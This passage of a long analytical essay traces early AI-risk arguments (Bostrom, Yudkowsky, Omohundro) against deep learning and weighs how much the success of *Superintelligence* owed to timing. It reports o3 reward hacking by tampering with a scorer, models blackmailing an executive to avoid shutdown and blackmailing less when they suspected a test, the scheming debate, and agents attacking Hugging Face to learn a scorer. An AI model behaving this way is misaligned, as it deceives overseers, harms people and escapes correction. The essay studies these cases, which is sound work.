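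Reward hacking later appeared in commercial systems. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described giving OpenAI's o3 and other models programming and research tasks and looking for runs in which they cheated. On one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned that answer and interfered with how the scorer measured time.

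On a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 per cent. On a larger and more varied set, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 per cent. METR thought the gap probably arose mainly because the models could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. The 30 per cent rate is therefore a poor guide to how often o3 would cheat on ordinary work. When METR's staff asked o3 whether one of these tricks was what the user had intended, it answered no all ten times.

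This result bears on the dispute over GPT-4, because o3 could state what the user wanted and still did something else. Yudkowsky had insisted on this gap between stating a value and acting on it. Barnett's point also holds, since o3's answer correctly identified the cheating, and a company could use such answers to catch cheating.

Deep learning weakens the assumption that programmers write a system's goal into it. A critic in Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) still relied on this assumption when he argued that people have to put goals into software, but nobody chooses the individual weights of a trained network. The assumption served to illustrate the danger that a machine would satisfy the letter of its instructions but not their intent. Deep learning supports that concern, because the mistake now lies in the reward or the training examples instead of a written goal.

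### Do trained systems maximise anything?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales describes Omohundro's case for expecting advanced machines to maximise expected utility as surprisingly simple. Ngo's objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) went further than Bostrom's doubts of 2012. Ngo largely agreed with the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

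The claim that a machine will maximise utility does not, on its own, rule out any behaviour, because an observer can always find a utility function that fits what the machine did. Omohundro's traveller, for example, pays $300 to move between three cities and ends up where she began. If her utility depends only on which city she is in, she has wasted the money. If it depends on her whole history and she likes moving around, she has bought three enjoyable trips. The claim becomes a prediction only when somebody adds that the utility concerns simple facts about the world, such as the number of paperclips, and the theorem does not establish this. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he had used, but he still held to the general point.

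Katja Grace defended a weaker version of the old claim in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). An agent that notices that its preferences conflict has a reason to repair them, its makers have a reason to prefer designs that don't waste effort, and consistent agents may beat inconsistent ones in competition. These pressures push machines towards consistent goals, but the argument doesn't show how far. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* adds that the goal-directedness companies will pay for may not be the kind that leads a machine to seek control of everything. For example, an assistant has to plan to book a holiday well, but it need not care about anything after the trip.

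### The counting argument

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a newer argument, from a long report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. The report was about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. One of Carlsmith's reasons for taking scheming seriously was that an AI needs a fairly specific goal to behave well without scheming, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training. Because there are more possible schemers, training might be expected to produce one. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if people used standard methods to train goal-directed AIs capable of it.

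Belrose and Pope answered by applying the same argument to arithmetic. Researchers had trained a network to add two four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits all the examples could give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to a new problem, and only one is right. For two new problems, it could give about 400 million combinations of answers. Almost every function that fits the examples is therefore useless on new problems. But trained networks learn to add, because training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit.

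They also cited an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced networks that scored almost perfectly on their training examples but barely better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same examples passed close to these networks but ended at a different network, which got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who only counts possibilities. It is less reassuring about goals, because the new examples in such experiments resemble the old ones. The program that hoarded keys had also generalised well until the number of boxes changed. Carlsmith replied that he had relied more on a looser version of the argument, and that his report contained other arguments. He added that it would be very good news if all of them were wrong.

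Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that an AI has a separate slot for its goal, which training might fill with anything. They thought a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that people call the pattern a goal when this helps to describe it. If so, a chatbot that reliably behaves well has no hidden aim. But this depends on what companies train it to do. The researcher Alex Turner criticised several of the standard arguments in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, but he excluded systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote in the discussion. Companies have since done a great deal of this training to make models that can work alone for hours.

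### Tests of goal-directed misbehaviour

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models would do harm to protect a goal or themselves. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account. In one test, they instructed the model to promote American industry. The model learned from the emails that an executive with different aims would switch it off that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers did not tell it to use this information.

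Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Many of them first wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong but would prevent the shutdown. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

The behaviour closely matches that of Omohundro's chess robot. But the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and the emails made the affair hard to overlook. Language models are also trained on many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and on the early papers on AI risk, so they may have been continuing a familiar plot. A real executive would be blackmailed whatever the cause, but the cause affects how often this would happen outside a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use at the time.

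In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. That knowledge helps with almost any scored task, so seeking it is a good example of an instrumental aim in Bostrom's sense.

### Consistent goals or erratic mistakes

A maximiser with the wrong goal would fail in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues tested whether language models do so in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same tasks many times, including science questions, programming problems and questions about safety, and divided the errors into two parts:

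error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but it comes entirely from variance. The researchers called the share of error due to variance "incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

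The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no more coherent and sometimes less so. The researchers concluded that future accidents might resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure is a share of the error, so it can rise even when a model's answers become more consistent. If a better model cuts the bias part from 60 to 5 and the variance part from 40 to 15, its incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although its answers scatter much less. A system can also try a different method each time and still pursue the same goal, as o3 did when it looked for ways to raise its score. The experiment is good evidence against expecting every failure of a capable model to be purposeful, but weaker evidence about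 what a model pursues when it succeeds.

The assumption that advanced AI will maximise expected utility has weakened as a general prediction. Tests support instrumental convergence, which requires only that a system plan ahead for a goal. It is still unclear whether more training on long tasks will produce goals that stay the same across situations.

### One project or many

Yudkowsky was confident that progress would be sudden, confined to one place and possible without much computing power. Garfinkel (2022) counted this among Yudkowsky's doubtful forecasts in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. Language models improved over several years as companies spent more on computing, and rival companies released models of similar ability within months of one another. This is closer to what Robin Hanson had expected, although he thought brain emulations would come first.

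Steady progress so far does not rule out a later intelligence explosion. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that the direct route to an explosion was automating AI research and development, and that this did not naturally involve an agent rewriting itself. Ngo and colleagues noted that developers were already using machine learning to speed up programming and to design chips, algorithms and training data.

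Such a process could look gradual for a long time and then accelerate. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI does its part of the research a hundred times faster than people. If it can do 80 per cent of the work, research as a whole goes only about five times faster, because people still do the rest at their usual speed. If it can do 99 per cent, research goes about fifty times faster. Most of the gain comes from automating the last fifth of the work. A shortage of computing power could still slow the process, since researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work.

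The idea that a small project could take everyone by surprise is weaker when applied to deep learning systems. It is still undecided whether automated research will lead to an intelligence explosion, and whether one company could then get far enough ahead to matter.

### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares defended the old conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), this time with an argument centred on deep learning. They describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted" because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not what the finished weights do. The procedure also rewards behaviour regardless of the motive behind it.

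Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet things because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which helped them pass on their genes. Once people had the technology, they made ice cream, and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody watching those ancestors could have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to be helpful will similarly acquire preferences that produce helpful behaviour in training but different behaviour when the AI has more power. It would then pursue something strange, and people would be an obstacle to getting it.

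This version requires the AI to have strong preferences about the world that people did not intend, and to become powerful enough to act on them. It does not require a programmer who writes down a foolish goal or a machine that maximises perfectly. Yudkowsky had worried about trained systems since at least 2004, so the book mostly gives more weight to a reason he already had, though Garfinkel might see justification drift here.

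The philosopher William MacAskill thought the analogy between evolution and AI training was weak. Companies can train an AI in situations designed to expose bad motives, correct it in detail and study its internal workings, whereas evolution could not choose its test cases or look ahead. He also objected that an AI with somewhat wrong preferences would not necessarily want to take over, since it might be cautious or prefer to make a deal. The training methods are real advantages over evolution, but how much they help depends on how well companies use them, and METR's figures show that o3 cheated after OpenAI had trained it to be helpful.

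Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, questioned the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. The claim is easiest to accept if AI jumps from harmless to unstoppable, as the early writers had expected, but she found that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer did much to defend that idea. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. They have already learned some things this way, because models have cheated and blackmailed clumsily enough for people to notice. Bostrom, however, had cautioned against counting on such warnings.

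Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress must include a first time when an AI could succeed in taking over, and that no earlier test can reproduce that situation. One result from the blackmail experiment supports them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

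## How far the timing was chance

The early arguments only partly fit deep learning, so their accuracy cannot fully explain why the public took them up just as deep learning succeeded. A Guardian reporter who interviewed Bostrom in 2016 wrote of a "happy accident of timing", while Bostrom credited the fast progress of deep learning. Both can be right, since progress in AI may explain why people wanted a book about superintelligence, and chance may explain why one was ready.

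Chance is one of five possible explanations for the timing. Cheaper computing could have produced both the early research and the breakthroughs. People involved in both could have helped one influence the other. Wealthy patrons and a close circle of friends could have promoted the worry about AI until it caught on. Hindsight could also make the timing look more remarkable than it was.

### What Bostrom knew when he began

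Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, treats Bostrom's book partly as a response to machine learning. He writes that as AI came out of a long slump in the early 2010s, researchers at FHI began to think more about the risks of its latest advances, and Bostrom started a book on catastrophic risks. Sandberg dates the start of the book to 2009, which is probably more accurate, because he worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed and Khatchadourian also describes Bostrom struggling with the book when the AAAI panel met in February 2009.

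Ough may still be right about what came later. In 2017 FHI set up a programme to study how governments and companies should manage AI, and Sandberg says that the deep learning revolution had made such questions more pressing. Progress in machine learning helped to keep the institute working on AI, which it had taken up for other reasons.

Bostrom did not time the book to a forecast either. In a September 2014 article, *Five ways superintelligence revolution might happen*, he complained that some reviewers credited him with a strong opinion about when superintelligence would arrive, and he said he had none.

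The publication date depended on how long Bostrom took to write the book. If he had finished in three years instead of five, it would have come out in 2012, at about the time of the ImageNet contest and before anyone outside the field had heard of it. If he had kept to his plan to cover every existential risk, the book might have resembled Rees's, where readers could easily miss the part about AI. Bostrom chose AI because he had thought it important since the 1990s, for reasons unrelated to AlexNet, so it was luck that his book coincided with the rise of deep learning.

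### Computing power as a common cause

Both histories depended on the falling price of computing. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs tend to improve at the rate their makers get access to faster machines, and predicted that cheap computers would have the power of a human brain in the 2020s. In the same year Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list that many transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first half of the new century. He began his explanation with Moore's law, the regular doubling of processor speed. The trend in chips thus led people to take superintelligence seriously while computers were still far too slow for it.

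This would also explain why the concern about risk came before the rise of deep learning. People who trusted the trend in computing power could start worrying as soon as they extrapolated it, but nobody could train a large network until the hardware existed. A lead of ten or fifteen years is not surprising if the early worriers were acting on the computers they expected.

Bostrom's 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, shows how much the trend could predict. Bostrom pointed out that brains do many simple things at once, so a computer that imitated one could use a great number of moderately fast processors instead of extremely fast ones. Graphics cards work in roughly this way. He also mentioned a machine on order for the US government that would perform 3 trillion operations a second and cost $94 million. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet fourteen years later had cost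 about $1,000 new and, by Nvidia's specifications, had about the same speed, though the figures count somewhat different kinds of arithmetic.

His predictions about money and software were less accurate. He inferred from the $94 million price that even massive extra funding would add very little computing power in the short term. But after 2012, extra spending was the main reason the computing power used for leading AI systems grew so quickly. He expected the software to come from neuroscience. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that scientists were not far from identifying them. AlexNet instead used backpropagation, which he had described as biologically unrealistic.

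Bostrom's dates for the first supercomputers to match the brain also covered a long period, from 2004 to 2024. AI researchers might then have to wait up to ten more years for machines of that power, which extends the range to 2034. Deep learning succeeded within those thirty years, but almost any other advance that depended on computers would have done so too. Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, until 2012. Sandberg adds that such forecasts can fail if better algorithms reduce the computing needed. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) made the looser claim that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within half a century.

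Cheap computing therefore explains why deep learning and research on AI risk both developed in the same few decades, but not why the book and the breakthrough came within two years of each other. It also doesn't explain why so few people worried. Moore's law was well known in the chip industry, but hardly anyone there studied human extinction.

Khatchadourian suggests another common cause in the history of AI itself. After the early programs failed outside the laboratory, researchers gave up trying to build a whole mind and worked on separate problems such as vision and speech. These were hard enough that questions about the consequences of success seemed distant, even silly. That left outsiders free to imagine what a complete machine might be like. This explains well why philosophers and self-taught enthusiasts did most of the early work on AI risk. It explains the timing less well, because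 researchers began dividing the problem decades before 2000.

### People who belonged to both histories

Direct influence is easiest to find at DeepMind, whose founders met their first large investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. But DeepMind had no part in the breakthrough of 2012, so this influence cannot have caused it.

Progress in deep learning did affect what happened after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. AlphaGo's victory gave newspapers a reason to write about superintelligence, and Shane Legg had co-founded DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind to monitor AI, also brought the book to many readers. He saw deep learning more closely than almost anyone else who recommended the book, which probably made him readier to believe it. His endorsement and the progress of AI are therefore not entirely separate explanations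 for the book's success.

### Patrons and friends

Bostrom's institute, FHI, owed its existence to one rich man, James Martin. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, told him that Martin was planning to fund research on the future. Ough calls this opportunity "a stroke of luck". According to institute legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, though Bostrom says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid to set up FHI.

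Martin's school supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's money up to 2016, though nobody gave the money with deep learning in mind. The researchers did not have to teach, and Bostrom could spend five years on a book with no obvious place in any academic discipline. If Martin had chosen another university, Bostrom might have written the same book much later, or written only the papers.

The people involved also knew one another well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all belonged to the Extropians' list, and Bostrom and Sandberg lodged for a time in the house of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Khatchadourian later named Parfit as one of two eminent moral philosophers who considered *Superintelligence* important. Parfit's judgement deserved respect, but because Bostrom had lived in his house, his praise is weaker evidence of the book's wider appeal than a stranger's would be.

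Some scholars think such ties shaped the whole field. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues and by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. These critics object to AI safety's links with effective altruism (the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good), with the rationalist community around LessWrong, and with longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today). They argue that the links made researchers think alike and kept outsiders out. Gebru and Torres also trace the wish to build AGI to the same family of movements, which would mean that the race to build it and the warnings about it had the same source.

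This fits Legg, and to some extent the founders of OpenAI. The movements can help explain why some companies set out to build AGI, but deep learning came from people such as Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, who had other interests.

Sandberg accepts part of the criticism, saying that FHI's intellectual culture spread through the rationalist and effective altruist networks. He partly blames Oxford for the lack of variety, writing that university rules favoured people with conventional academic careers and sometimes practically prevented FHI from hiring candidates from under-represented groups. Bo and colleagues report that safety research has since broadened in response to its critics to include governance and the safety of whole systems rather than single programs.

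The critics could be right that the network was a small group of friends, but the friends' worries could still be correct. Their closeness may even have helped with the timing. Nobody could have published a thorough book on superintelligence in 2014 unless somebody had kept the subject going through the years when it brought ridicule and very little money, and a loose collection of interested strangers would probably have drifted away.

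Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the argument about superintelligence was really about religion, with people "turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition". This may describe some believers, but it doesn't explain why interest grew when it did, because the human condition was much the same in 2004, when hardly anyone paid attention to the argument.

### How many chances there were

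A coincidence becomes less impressive when there were several opportunities for one. Suppose that a popular warning could come out in any of the 20 years from 2000 to 2019, and that three of those years are favourable because striking advances in AI have just reached the news. One book has a 3 in 20, or 15 per cent, chance of good timing. With five books, the chance that every one of them misses is

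0.85⁵ = 0.44

so the chance that at least one is well timed is about 56 per cent. Five is a realistic number, since Joy, Rees, Kurzweil and Barrat had all written for the public before Bostrom did. If Kurzweil had been the lucky one, people would now be asking how he managed it.

The calculation makes four assumptions, none of them quite true: every year is equally likely, the authors choose their years independently, we can identify the favourable years without looking at which book succeeded, and good timing is enough for success.

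Barrat and Bostrom wrote at about the same time and drew on the same ideas. If all five works had been bound to appear in the same year, they would count as one attempt, and the chance would fall back to 15 per cent. The real chance lies somewhere between these extremes.

The favourable years are harder to identify. Choosing 2014 to 2016 because Bostrom's book did well then would be circular. If 2013 also counts, Barrat's book was well timed too, but it had little visible effect. AI also kept advancing after 2016, and a book published just after AlphaGo's victory might have done even better than Bostrom's. If all seven years from 2013 to 2019 were favourable, one book has a 35 per cent chance of good timing, and the chance that at least one of five succeeds rises to 88 per cent. On this count, Bostrom was lucky mainly because he didn't finish too early.

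Good timing is also not enough by itself, as Barrat's case suggests. If only one well-timed book in three catches on, each book's overall chance falls to 5 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five books catches on is about 23 per cent. If Brundage (2015) was right to rank Bostrom's book above Barrat's, quality explains some of the difference in their success.

FHI also had several chances to anticipate an important development. Sandberg describes its method as finding neglected subjects early, showing that researchers could make progress on them, and passing them on to others. Besides AI, it studied human enhancement, copies of human brains in software, nanotechnology, extraterrestrial life, pandemics and the mathematical models that insurers use. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology who joined FHI in 2011, published *Radical Abundance* in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence*.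 The kind of manufacturing he described has not arrived, so his book does not look prophetic.

Pandemics, another of the institute's subjects, became urgent in 2020. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk for general readers, had its release event at FHI on 6 March, two weeks before Britain's first lockdown. Sandberg says that the pandemic made decision-makers much more interested in global risks, and Britain's prime minister quoted the book in a speech to the United Nations. The book was written before the outbreak, so its timing was luck. Preparation also mattered, because FHI's biosafety team noticed the outbreak early and warned colleagues to get ready to work from home.

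Sandberg concludes that researchers should write about subjects before they become "cool" and then stay with them. This is sensible advice and probably describes what FHI did well, but it comes from an institute whose subjects did become important. People who spent twenty years preparing for something that never happened are less likely to write a history of it, so the advice that gets published makes patience look more reliable than it is.

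### What the attention followed

It is hard to tell from yearly counts of searches or news stories whether people were responding to the book, its famous supporters or advances in AI, because all three came in 2014. Hawking's warning first appeared in April, Musk tweeted about the book only about fifteen weeks later, in August, and by November programs could write captions for photographs.

How journalists introduced the subject gives a small clue. The Irish Times' *Is artificial intelligence the greatest threat to humankind?* discussed Hawking, who had recently warned against complacency, before turning to Bostrom, and told readers that "serious thinkers" were now worried. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's victory, the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) introduced Bostrom's fear as a consequence of "rapidly advancing research". Two articles are a small sample, but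 they are consistent with the order of events, in which well-known people vouched for the worry before most readers had seen much of the new AI.

FHI's income gives a longer series. Sandberg's history lists these as the larger sums:

| Years | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
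| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, first round of grants | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The European Research Council also gave €2 million after the book came out. The 2018 grant alone was more than three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors together had provided since 2005. But the philosophy faculty later froze hiring, and FHI never spent much of the grant. The institute grew from three salaried researchers besides its director to around 40 staff at its peak.

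The two years between the ImageNet contest and the book are the best evidence of how much the timing mattered. FHI had secured its second grant from Martin's school in 2011, before the contest, and Amlin wanted help with its models of natural catastrophes, so neither was responding to deep learning. The new money for AI risk came only after the book, the endorsements and the Puerto Rico conference, and total spending on such research nearly quadrupled from 2014 to 2016. The success of deep learning was therefore not enough to persuade donors to fund work on the danger. A famous author and a large audience had not been enough either when Joy's essay appeared, at a time when AI had few impressive results.

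This evidence suggests that the book and its backers both mattered, and that deep learning made both more persuasive. It cannot show how much each contributed. Musk, for instance, invested in AI, promoted the book and donated to the research.

### The waves of 2023 and 2026

Public concern rose again in 2023, and this time the cause is much easier to identify. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could try it. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The open letter of January 2015 did not contain the word "extinction".

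Experts' forecasts also differed between the two periods. The median date for human-level AI had moved later by 2016, but Sandberg reports that the follow-up surveys of 2022 and 2023 gave successively earlier dates. People in 2014 were mostly responding to an argument about machines that did not exist, while many in 2023 had used the AI they were responding to.

If Bostrom had never written *Superintelligence*, ChatGPT would still have alarmed people, and some of them would have worked out that a more capable successor might be dangerous. But they would have had fewer organisations to turn to and fewer existing ideas to draw on. The centre that grew out of FHI's governance programme had been independent since 2021, and Sandberg describes a worldwide network of similar institutes by the time he wrote. In this respect the early start mattered more in 2023 than in 2014, when there was little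 for an interested politician or student to join.

By 2026 people who warned about AI could also point to things AI systems had done outside the laboratory, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. People could find this worrying without accepting a theory of superintelligence, and it would have been news even if nobody had studied AI risk in 2002. Several of the specialists Bo and colleagues interviewed said that research was also turning from hypothetical problems towards interactions between people and the AI systems they already use.
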